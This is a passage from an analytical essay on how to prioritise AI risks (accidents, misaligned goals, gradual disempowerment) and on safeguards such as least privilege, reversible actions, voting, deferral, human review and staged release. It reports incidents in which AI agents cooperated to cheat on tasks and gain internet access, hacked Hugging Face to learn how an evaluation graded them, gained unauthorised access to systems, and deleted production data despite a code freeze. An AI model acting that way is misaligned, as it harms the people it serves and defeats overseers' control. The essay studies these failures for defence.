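- Slow accumulation first: they will come from many small changes that gradually take control away from people.
- No general ranking: sudden and gradual harms make each other worse, so effort should go to measures that limit both.

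### Accidents first

Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI to resemble industrial accidents, because errors become more scattered during long reasoning, build up over a long task and often can't be undone. If each step has a one-in-1,000 chance of a serious error, a 200-step task has an 18% chance of at least one.

*Normal Accidents* (1984), by the sociologist Charles Perrow, explains how small errors become disasters. Perrow wrote it after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, where a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A control-room light suggested the valve had closed, but it showed only that the plant had sent the signal to close it. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling.

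Perrow blamed two properties of such plants. Their parts interact in ways that designers and operators do not foresee, and they are tightly coupled, so a fault spreads before anyone can intervene. He argued that a system with both properties will sooner or later have a serious accident, however careful its operators are. Extra safety devices can even increase the danger, because they add parts that can interact.

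Groups of AI agents can have both properties. One agent's odd output may become another's instruction within seconds, and the second agent may act on it before anyone reads it. In a chatbot, the same error would only produce a strange answer.

Critics of this view can point out that accidents usually stop. A machine that malfunctions at random does not resist repair, and malfunctions in different places are not coordinated. The disasters at Bhopal and Chernobyl were terrible, but neither threatened humanity as a whole.

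However, an accident can set off harm that keeps spreading. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight reflected by clouds for American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. An automated system that responded within seconds would have left no time for that judgement. The case for putting accidents first is therefore strongest where AI controls weapons, power grids or other systems whose failure can spread, and much weaker for AI that works in isolation.

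Researchers also disagree about how far people can prevent such accidents. Studies of "high-reliability organisations", such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, found that some groups run complex, tightly coupled systems with very few accidents. They train constantly, keep backups and let even junior staff halt an operation. If AI operators can do the same, money spent on preventing accidents will achieve a lot. If Perrow was right, it would be better to keep AI out of the most dangerous systems.

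The *Hot Mess* paper only partly supports the view that accidents come first, because Hägele and colleagues also conclude that research on reward hacking and badly specified goals has become relatively more important. They worry that a mistake in the training objective would remain after random errors had shrunk. Their results are a reason to worry less about goals that arise in training without anyone rewarding them, but not less about goals that developers reward by mistake.

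### Wrong goals first

The most pessimistic version of this view comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Problem* that an AI far more capable than people would very probably be goal-oriented and would very probably have the wrong goals. They expect human extinction if researchers build such a system with anything like current methods.

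A wrong goal is more dangerous than a random fault because it directs many separate actions toward the same outcome. Suppose a harmful plan needs 20 correct choices, each between two options. An agent that chooses at random will get all 20 right about once in a million attempts, while an agent that has the goal and understands the options will get them right every time and look for another way if someone blocks the first. Copies of a model share the same parameters, so a goal that appears in one copy may appear in thousands.

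Those copies may cooperate. In a review of the past year, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) describes groups of OpenAI agents that worked together over the summer to cheat on tasks and gain internet access. Some groups chose leaders. The description draws on an account by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, and its terms from human politics may make the behaviour sound more deliberate than it was. But it describes many agents pursuing a shared goal, which independent random errors would not produce.

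People can prioritize the risk of wrong goals without believing that today's models have them. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, evhub (2025) calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about later ones. A weaker system's good behavior may reveal little about how a stronger one would behave, since an agent with no chance of seizing power gains nothing by trying. Abilities can also change quickly. Bensinger and colleagues give the example of the board game Go, where AI went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest.

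*Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?* (RohanS, 2026) reports a discussion among people who work on AI risk about how consistent the goal would have to be. RohanS was about 90% confident that current AIs try to do roughly what their developers and users want on the vast majority of inputs. If they do, RohanS saw about an 80% chance that this would remain true up to the first superintelligent systems, so the chance of both is about 72%. RohanS still thought the chance of an existential catastrophe could exceed 10%, because of what such systems might do on the few remaining inputs.

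Owen Cotton-Barratt disagreed, saying that most of the risk comes from AIs that consistently have large unintended goals, though rare lapses make such AIs more likely to arise. At a billion uses a day, a one-in-a-million lapse would happen 1,000 times a day. These lapses are far more dangerous if the copies involved can preserve their aim and find one another than if each lapse ends with its conversation.

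Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats the two cases separately, as "pervasive" and "context-dependent" misalignment. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that its models have severe pervasive misalignment it has failed to detect. If they did, it thinks safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe, compared with "likely" for most kinds of harm from the context-dependent form. One plausible reason is that developers use copies of a model to monitor other copies, which works badly if all of them share the same aim.

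Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research could show the true risk to be zero. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and more measurements then settled whether it would. The risk of nuclear war over the next decade is different, because no measurement could settle whether one will happen.

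Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that organisations give a system more power only after it has proved itself in less important work. If someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips as fast as possible and it steals them, its owner will shut it down long before anyone lets it run a factory. But a system might behave well only while people are watching. They reply that developers can treat deception as an engineering problem and have the advantage of being able to examine a model's internals.

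Kapoor and Narayanan changed part of their argument after a series of incidents in the summer of 2026. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they concede that they had paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. This concession is serious because a model in testing can do damage before any organisation has decided whether to trust it.

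A takeover would also require far more reliability than current agents have, which is another reason to doubt one. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, cites a test of real tax work in which the best models were right 78% of the time on one attempt, but right five times in a row only 29% of the time. A model that was right 78% of the time on each independent attempt would also be right five times in a row 29% of the time. If both figures describe the same model, its failures seem to be scattered across attempts instead of confined to certain tax returns.

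That argument works well against plans that a single failure would ruin. An AI with a 99% chance of escaping notice each day has less than a 3% chance of staying hidden for a year. The argument works less well where one success is enough, because 300 independent attempts to break into a computer system, each with a 1% chance, have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Skorburg also expects the gap between AI's capability and its reliability to close eventually.

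### Slow accumulation first

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two kinds of existential risk from AI. A decisive risk is a sudden event, such as an AI takeover. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller disruptions that weaken a society's ability to recover. She compares accumulative risk to climate change, which results from many emissions that each matter little on their own.

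Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described one way this could happen in the essay *What Failure Looks Like* (2019). AI is easier to train for things people can measure than for things they want. A police force can measure reported crimes more easily than crimes committed, and a company can measure whether it persuaded customers more easily than whether it helped them. As AI becomes better at raising the measured number, the gap between that number and the real aim may grow. It is a statistical bias, and it is hard to notice because every system appears to be succeeding.

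In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a different mechanism, which works even if every AI does exactly what its owner asks. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If AI takes over most of these roles, institutions will need people less, and people will have less power to make demands. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages has a strong reason to keep workers employed and healthy. That reason weakens if most of the revenue comes from a few companies that run AI systems.

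Kulveit and colleagues argue that losses in one area would speed up losses in others. Those who gain wealth from AI could use it to influence politics, and political decisions could bring them more wealth. AI-made media could also change what people think is normal or worth defending. Each organisation would have good reasons for its decisions, since one that kept people in slower, more expensive roles might lose to competitors.

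Skorburg thinks the unreliability of current AI makes this more likely even as it makes a takeover less likely. To get reliable results, organisations will rebuild their work around what AI can do, and some of these changes will be hard to reverse. So far, the handover seems limited. Skorburg cites interviews and surveys of more than a hundred people who build agents, in which 68% of the deployed agents that could be measured took at most ten steps before a person intervened. The builders deliberately limited the agents to make them reliable. As agents improve, this reason for keeping people involved will weaken.

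A slow process should also leave more time to correct it. Narayanan and Kapoor regard harms such as rising inequality, mass surveillance and a weaker free press as extremely serious, but doubt that they would end humanity. They compare these harms with those of the Industrial Revolution, when exploitation and harsh working conditions provoked strong political movements.

During the Industrial Revolution, factory workers could win better conditions by striking because the factories needed them. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people will lose this leverage. Critics can reply that people don't have to work to keep power. Pensioners vote, shareholders control companies, and a country could give its citizens a legal share of the income from AI. The two sides therefore disagree largely about whether such rights would last once their holders were no longer economically necessary.

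The theory is also hard to test. Almost any social problem can look like part of a gradual decline, and such a decline isn't visible in chat logs like those Sharma and colleagues studied. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how much influence people still have over the economy, culture and government compared with AI. A clear loss of influence in several countries that use AI heavily would be much better evidence than a list of separate harms.

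### No general ranking

Someone who rejects a general ranking can start from how the risks combine. Suppose there is a one-in-100 chance each year of a severe AI failure, and a one-in-100 chance that institutions fail to contain it. The yearly chance of a catastrophe is then one in 10,000. If years of misleading information and lost expertise raise the chance of failed containment to one in 20, the yearly chance of a catastrophe rises to one in 2,000, even though AI systems fail no more often.

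Someone who compared only direct harms would miss this effect. They would count the small distortions as misinformed voters or worse decisions, but not as a cause of the later disaster. Christiano described a similar combination in the second half of his essay. He feared that influence-seeking AI systems might spread through a society that had come to depend on them, then fail together during a war, a natural disaster or some other shock.

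Because the two chances multiply, halving either one halves the chance of a catastrophe. It therefore makes sense to start with the one that is easier to reduce, which depends on who is deciding. A company that develops advanced agents can do a lot to prevent them from escaping a test. A hospital can do very little about that, but it can keep enough trained staff to work safely when its AI fails.

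Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means acting before harm occurs to limit the damage when it does. Their examples include protecting the free press, improving technical expertise in government, requiring companies to report incidents, and protecting whistleblowers. They expect these measures to help whatever happens with AI. Their essay presented resilience mainly as a response to catastrophic risks, but in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* they write that they should have been clearer about its role against diffuse ones.

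If AI develops as they expect, they consider discrimination, inequality and the concentration of power far more important than catastrophic misalignment. They avoid ranking these risks only when they recommend policies, because they doubt that experts will ever agree about the future of AI and want measures that still help if their own view is wrong.

Some measures against one danger increase the other. Limiting powerful models to a few companies would make a dangerous system easier to contain. But it would also concentrate power and make many products depend on the same few models, so their errors would be more strongly correlated. Publishing a model's parameters has the opposite effects, and the release can't be undone. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend cautiously promoting open models for now while preparing to change course, an approach that depends on having time to do so.

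Resilience may also fail against the most extreme shocks, since a society can't recover from an event that kills everyone. *AI is not normal technology* identifies biosecurity as the most concrete catastrophic risk. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that controls on dangerous materials and equipment work whether or not an attacker uses AI. Governments would have to pay for such defences, but the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* acknowledges that governments have so far been reluctant to invest in resilience.

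### The evidence from 2026

Two reviews by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, are relevant to how reassuring the absence of a catastrophe should be. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. Their best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They judged Anthropic's report "far from adequate" for confidently ruling out misalignment, and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

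The review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages, but METR says that Anthropic removed nothing and that the conclusions stayed the same.

This finding supports those who say that we can learn little about stronger systems from today's record. If good training had kept the risk low, the same training might work on the next model. Limited ability can't be relied on in the same way, because developers are working to remove the limits. But the finding does not show that the models have a hidden goal, and it is also consistent with Skorburg's view that current AI could not carry out a takeover.

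The limits may not last long. A second METR review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), examines the danger that AI could speed up AI research. Anthropic shared much more unpublished data for this review. METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

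Better tests could reduce the reliance on models' limited ability, but Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI might try to escape human control. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but their models may just have learned in training to score well on them.

The clearest real-world case so far is from July 2026, when, according to Kapoor and Narayanan, hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. The agents did not act aimlessly, but their goal was narrow. Breaking the rules to get a better grade is a form of reward hacking, and this account gives no sign that the agents sought power for its own sake.

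Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives a similar explanation for the incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It attributes them to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm "in pursuit of a narrow task". These cases fit the prediction by Hägele and colleagues that reward hacking would become relatively more important.

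Security specialists saw the Hugging Face incident mainly as a failure to take basic precautions. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented it, and they think extra money would achieve more if spent on control than on alignment. But they don't think control is solved, because more capable agents will need better methods. Containing agents during tests helps whether the next failure is an accident or the pursuit of a wrong goal, so developers have a strong reason to fund it whichever view they hold.

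The incident provides less support for the view that slow accumulation comes first. Kapoor and Narayanan note that the public reacted fiercely even though the harm was small, which suggests that institutions can still respond to a sudden failure. They are also encouraged that the behaviour came to light while the agents were far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their tracks. This second point is weaker because agents that hid their tracks well would not appear in the record.

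### Whether one worry crowds out another

Some critics fear that talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI already causes. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 participants, published in 2025. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophic risks but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias. Whichever headlines they read, participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophic risks.

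The experiments show that one worry doesn't automatically displace another in people's minds, at least in the short term, but they don't show that the same is true of institutions. A person can worry more about everything at once, but a safety team that assigns an engineer to one problem has one fewer for the rest, and a parliament has limited time for debates. Records of how companies and governments divide their staff and money would be better evidence of whether one problem takes resources from another.

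Surveys suggest that ordinary users think first about errors they can see. When Anthropic interviewed more than 80,000 Claude users about their hopes and fears for AI, they mentioned unreliability more than any other concern. But a model that gives the same wrong answer every time is also unreliable, so these users don't necessarily want erratic failures tackled first. Such surveys also tend to miss systematic harms, much as incident databases do, because users can't report a bias they haven't noticed. People who use Claude may also have different concerns from people who avoid AI or whose employer or landlord uses it to make decisions about them.

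Experts and the public are similarly concerned about some AI harms. In a Pew Research Center comparison published in April 2025, 55% of both US adults and AI experts were highly concerned about bias in AI decisions, and 66% of adults and 70% of experts were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI. The two groups differed much more over job losses, with 56% of adults highly concerned but only 25% of experts.

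The security researcher Nicholas Carlini argues that people who worry about present harms and people who worry about extinction should work together. His *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* places both kinds of harm on one spectrum, with extinction as a more extreme version of dangers many people already accept. The survey results suggest that such an alliance could find public support. But they don't help much in dividing a fixed budget, because Pew asked about each concern separately and Anthropic did not ask users what they would give up to reduce the one they named.

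## Limiting the damage from erratic failures

Nobody can predict exactly which blunder an AI agent will make next, so a deployer should start by limiting the damage any blunder can do. Voting, deferral and human review can then reduce the number of blunders, but each lets some through.

### Restricting access and keeping actions reversible

The simplest limit is least privilege, which means giving an agent access only to what its task requires. Pan and colleagues recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, trusting it with no more authority than an unknown account, and using permissions and checks that it cannot waive. Lemkin's code freeze was only an instruction, and the agent broke it. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes how an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished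 season. An agent that could write only to a copy would have left the original intact.

When a task requires access to live data, the deployer can try to make mistakes reversible. The nine-second database deletion that lifeof_jer described happened at PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental businesses. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates it to 24 April 2026. PocketOS kept its data with the cloud provider Railway. According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion made through Railway's dashboard, but deletions made through its programming interface, which the agent used, took effect at once. Railway recovered the data and then extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through the programming interface. The same mistake would now do far less harm, although the change doesn't make agents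 more careful.

The same command also deleted PocketOS's volume-level backups. In the forum thread *What are best practices for backing up the production data?*, Railway said it was separating backups from the storage they protect. A user in the thread pointed out that a backup in the same Railway project still disappears if someone deletes the project, though Railway allows 48 hours to recover it. A backup is much safer if the agent's credentials can't delete it.

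Even a good backup can't undo everything. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring the earlier state exactly:

- Someone has a complete record of that state.
- The person or agent responsible can write it back without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen the changed state or acted on it.

A backup meets only the first condition, and restoring one can destroy later work. In one of their database tests, removing a table the agent had created also erased a row another user had since added, yet the database looked exactly as it had before the agent acted.

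Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that agents can use into five classes of reversibility. Of the 203 tools that do more than read data, they put 115 in the least reversible class, which includes tools that send content to outsiders. These draft labels may be too lenient. When one of the researchers reviewed 148 of them with AI assistance, he agreed with 75 and moved 67 to a less reversible class.

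When a step can't be reversed exactly, developers can sometimes prepare an action that compensates for it, such as refunding a payment. *POLAR* (2026) describes one system that plans these actions in advance and runs them in reverse order after a failure. Another system saves a checkpoint before each group of actions, then keeps or reverts the whole group depending on how severe the result is. Such mechanisms are uncommon. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works included a way to roll back changes, and even fewer included a way to undo an outside effect such as a payment.

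Any action that remains irreversible should require a person's confirmation. Waghmare and Sufi estimated the burden of this requirement by replaying recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet under different rules. In 29 of the runs, an attack had succeeded and they could identify the harmful action.

| Rule for asking a person | Harmful actions caught, out of 29 | Requests in 1,209 ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|
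| Before high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Before any action that changes something | 18 | 1,895 |
| By reversibility class, and before outgoing calls once the agent has read data | 29 | 1,904 |

The third rule caught 11 more actions than the second only because it treated opening a web page as a possible leak. It triggered about 1.6 approval requests per ordinary run. At a minute per request, a company with 1,000 runs a day would need 26 hours of reviewers' time a day. The harmful actions came from attacks, so the test doesn't show how well the rules catch spontaneous errors. A replay also can't show whether reviewers would have refused the harmful requests.

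These safeguards can fail long before anyone notices. Operators discover a broken backup only when they try to restore it, so they should practise restoring. They can test permissions by attempting a forbidden command with the agent's credentials. If reviewers approve nearly every request within seconds, the confirmation step has probably stopped working.

### Repeating a task and taking a vote

If an agent's errors are random, running the task several times and taking the majority answer will remove many of them. Suppose each run answers a yes/no question correctly with probability p, independently of the others. A majority of five is right if three, four or five runs are right:

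10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

At p = 0.7, the three terms are 0.309, 0.360 and 0.168, which add up to 84%.

| Correct on one run | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 92% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 25% |

If each run is correct less than 50% of the time, every extra run makes the majority more likely to be wrong. With more than two possible answers, the correct one can win with less than half the votes if the wrong votes are spread out.

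A deployer can't predict from an average success rate how much voting will help. If an agent is right 74% of the time on every task, a majority vote over five runs raises its accuracy to 89%. If it is instead right 90% of the time on four-fifths of tasks and 10% of the time on the rest, its average is still 74%. But voting then raises the average only to 79%, and accuracy on the hard tasks drops from 10% to below 1%.

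Agreement is also misleading in the second case. All five runs agree on 59% of tasks, but a fifth of those unanimous answers are wrong. An operator who treated unanimity as proof would accept the wrong answers. Operators can discover this by checking a sample of unanimous answers against answers known to be correct.

Voting also multiplies the compute needed to run the model. Real runs share some of their errors, so the actual gain is smaller than in these figures. The averaging experiment by Hägele and colleagues did not change the consistent part of the error.

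Voting across several runs can make matters worse if the agent acts during each run, because a vote can't undo an irreversible action. If one run has a 1% chance of deleting something important, five live runs have a 4.9% chance that at least one of them will. The runs should therefore only propose an action, or work on separate copies, and one of them should carry out the winning proposal.

### What temperature zero does

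Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a language model chooses each word. At zero, the model always takes the most probable word, which makes its choices repeatable but not necessarily correct. If a model gives "approve" a probability of 60% and "reject" 40%, it will approve every time at temperature zero. When the right answer is "reject", the error rate rises from 60% to 100%. Voting across several runs no longer helps either, because every run gives the same answer.

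The output may still vary. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of the steps can change the result slightly. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The order can depend on how many other requests a server is handling. If two words are almost equally probable, a difference this small can change which one the model picks, and then everything after that word may differ. Rabanser and colleagues list this among the known causes of inconsistency.

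An agent's surroundings also change. A web search may return new results, a file may have moved, or a user may phrase the same request differently. Each change gives the model a new input, and setting the temperature to zero doesn't ensure consistent behavior across different inputs. This helps explain why the agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested were inconsistent even with adjustable randomness turned off where possible.

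Setting the temperature to zero helps reproduce a fault while debugging, but it is risky for safety testing because it can hide failures that appear under ordinary settings. This happened when Angell and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B.

### Deferring when confidence is low

An agent can also hand over the tasks it is likely to get wrong. This depends on two properties of its stated confidence. Calibration means that confidence matches accuracy, so answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Discrimination means that confidence is higher for successes than for failures. Researchers usually measure discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

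Suppose three agents each attempt 1,000 tasks and make 100 errors. A person has time to check 200 of the tasks and corrects every error among them.

| Agent | Stated confidence | Errors corrected | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on every task | 20 | 80 |
| B | 98% on 800 tasks, 58% on 200 | 84 | 16 |
| C | 99% on 800 tasks, 95% on 200 | 84 | 16 |

Agent A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't indicate which tasks to check, so the person has to pick them at random. Agent B is also calibrated, and its discrimination score is 0.86. Agent C has the same score but is far too confident about the harder tasks. A rule to defer tasks below 80% confidence would work for B but defer nothing for C. An operator with past results could fix this by raising C's threshold to 97%, but no threshold would help with A.

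The right threshold depends on the costs of checks and errors. If a check costs $10 and an error costs $200, a check is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 5%. Without deferral, B's errors would cost $20,000. Checking every task would cost $10,000. Checking only the 200 uncertain tasks would cost $5,200, with $2,000 for the checks and $3,200 for the 16 remaining errors. If the person caught only half the errors among those 200 tasks, the total would be $13,600.

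Rabanser and colleagues found that some of the latest models were worse at telling their wrong answers from their right ones on general-assistant tasks, so these models may be moving closer to agent A on such tasks. Deferral also misses the most worrying erratic failures, when the agent is confident and wrong.

Pan and colleagues would count it as a success when a system recognises that its reasoning is incomplete and passes the case to a person. That is sensible, but an agent that passed on every case would then have a perfect record, so a deployer should also report the deferral rate. The cases that an agent should have passed on but didn't are among the answers that nobody checked. For agent B, a random sample of 200 accepted answers should contain about four errors. If it contains twelve, the threshold probably no longer works.

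### What human reviewers catch and miss

A reviewer can reject an absurd answer without knowing the right one. In an example from Schneier and Sanders, a model might be as likely to propose that cabbages eat goats as to get a calculus question wrong. A reviewer needs to know calculus to catch the calculus mistake, but anyone can catch the one about cabbages. Plausible errors are more likely to get past a reviewer. Pan and colleagues mention a report that Deloitte Australia prepared for the government, which cited works that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a court. Each looked like an ordinary citation, so a reader would have had to look it up to discover that it was false.

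Some erratic failures look normal to a reviewer. A command that deletes the wrong database can look like any other line among hundreds. People also overlook obvious errors. In the hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues, some participants chose the unqualified candidate.

Attention declines when there is little to find. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, people searched cluttered images for a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did.

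At those rates, a person who checks 1,000 images misses 35 of 500 tools in the first case and three of ten in the second. The person misses fewer tools in total, but is about four times as likely to miss each one. A developer that makes its agent's errors 50 times rarer should therefore not expect the number that reviewers miss to fall by the same factor.

Drivers have a similar problem with cars that steer themselves but need constant supervision. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 2026) notes that the monotony of supervising can make drivers less attentive and that many drivers trust the technology too much.

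Even an alert person watching an agent live may be too slow to stop it. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* reports a claim that Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, or about 466 a second. Reviewers have to check such an action before it runs, and review works best when they see only the few actions that matter.

An operator can measure reviewers' attention by planting known errors, much as airports insert images of weapons into baggage scans. If reviewers catch 70 of 100 planted errors, they probably catch about 70% of similar real ones. Planting errors takes time, but it makes errors less rare, which may keep reviewers more alert. The measured catch rate doesn't apply to kinds of error that nobody planted, and reviewers who share a model's bias will miss that bias even if they look closely.

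### Releasing in stages

A staged release starts with few users or low-risk tasks and expands only if the results are good enough. Process industries such as chemicals have long used numerical thresholds for safety equipment. The international standard IEC 61508 sets four safety integrity levels (SILs) for protective functions, such as a valve that shuts down a plant in an emergency. For functions needed only occasionally, each level limits how often they may fail when needed. The last column of the table applies the rule of three.

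| Level | Failures allowed | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | fewer than 1 in 10 | 30 |
| SIL 2 | fewer than 1 in 100 | 300 |
| SIL 3 | fewer than 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | fewer than 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |

Rabanser and colleagues cite an even stricter figure for SIL 4, one in 100,000, which would take 300,000 clean trials.

These thresholds suit the safeguard around an agent better than the agent itself. Suppose an agent attempts a forbidden deletion once in 1,000 tasks, and a permission check fails to block one such attempt in 10,000. If the two failures are independent, a forbidden deletion gets through once in 10 million tasks, a rate that is nearly impossible to confirm by testing the agent alone. Independence is a reasonable assumption when the check is simple conventional software, but a poor one when the check is a second language model.

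Where a single failure would be very harmful, the deployer should also expand in small steps, even though this delays the benefits. If a stage ends without a failure but the true failure rate is at the rule-of-three limit, a next stage of the same size would have three failures on average, while one ten times as large would have 30.

The deployer should also decide beforehand what will halt the release. If incidents normally happen once a week, there is about a 2% chance of four or more in a week. Four incidents in a week would be a reasonable trigger if they are ordinary, but a single severe failure should be enough.

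### Waymo's record and its limits

Waymo's driverless taxis have shown reliability within a limited domain. The company opened its service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and added San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had about three crashes with serious injuries, 95% fewer than the 58 that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It also calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes with any injury.

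These are the company's own calculations, though they rely on crash reports that federal rules require. The IIHS study, an independent check on earlier data, covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counts only crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers overall, 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but the sample there was small.

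The record provides much weaker evidence about deaths because they are so rare. Even if no one had died in 271.3 million miles, the upper limit on the death rate would be about 1.1 per 100 million miles, just below the US average of about 1.2. Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeways, and its cities get no appreciable snow.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's taxis were involved in eight closed-lane incidents on freeways between 1 October and 6 November 2026, and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury. California barred the cars from its freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway trips in every market, having already halted them in California once earlier that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).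 It also recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles and is keeping them off freeways until it has a better remedy.

Waymo had gone through the usual stages. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, describes closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads. But an excellent record on city streets was poor evidence of how the cars would handle closed freeway lanes. Similarly, a coding agent that has worked well for months on test databases has not shown that it is safe on live ones. A deployer should therefore treat each new kind of task as a new stage, even if the number of users stays the same.

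The regulator acted on near misses, before anyone had been hurt. Acting that early requires a low threshold for reporting, which also brings in many minor incidents. IIHS researchers had to remove hundreds of duplicate records, and then judged that only 22% of 736 reported crashes of automated vehicles were serious enough that a person would have told the police.

Reporting also needs to continue after a repair. In December 2025, Waymo issued a software recall because its taxis had driven past stopped school buses. In November 2026, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, began examining whether the fix had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* says most of the reported incidents happened after the date on which Waymo said the new software was fully installed.

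US rules require companies to report crashes but not miles driven, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so other companies' crash rates remain unknown. Deployers of AI agents can avoid this problem by logging every task as well as every incident from the first stage.

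## Correcting systematic distortions

Backups and permission checks do little about a systematic distortion, because a tool that distorts results in the same direction every time can work exactly as specified and never trigger an alarm. An employer has to reduce the distortion directly, by changing the job applications the model reads, the instructions it receives, the model, or the rule that turns its output into a decision.

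### Hiding names and other clues

The simplest remedy is to remove the name before the model reads the application. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, a Japanese study from June 2026, tested this on five models. The models first scored 60 résumés from 1 to 10, each under 12 male and 12 female names, and female names scored 0.162 points higher on average. A filter then replaced the names with a placeholder. GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests with placeholders, so the researchers left it out of the comparison. In the other four models, the advantage of female names fell from 0.139 points to about 0.004.

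A drop of that size was expected, because the two versions of each résumé differed only in the name and redaction made them identical. The experiment shows that the models inferred gender from the name, but it can't show how well redaction works on real résumés, which contain other clues to gender.

In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) studied those clues in Singapore. They wrote 100 résumés without names and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that people there associate with four ethnic groups and two sexes. Models could infer both ethnicity and gender almost perfectly. Across 18 models, Chinese and Caucasian candidates generally ranked above equally qualified Indian and Malay ones. In head-to-head comparisons, the best-placed group's win rate was on average 6.5 percentage points higher than the worst-placed group's.

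Languages alone were enough to reveal ethnicity, but deleting that line as well would often fail to hide it. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested nine open-weight models on 620 Australian résumés that all listed only English. The models still identified the intended background in 76% of cases, from descriptions of community work and interests. They were right every time when the clues were explicit, and 9% to 69% of the time, depending on the model, when the clues were faint. To remove such clues, an employer would have to cut whole passages, including relevant experience.

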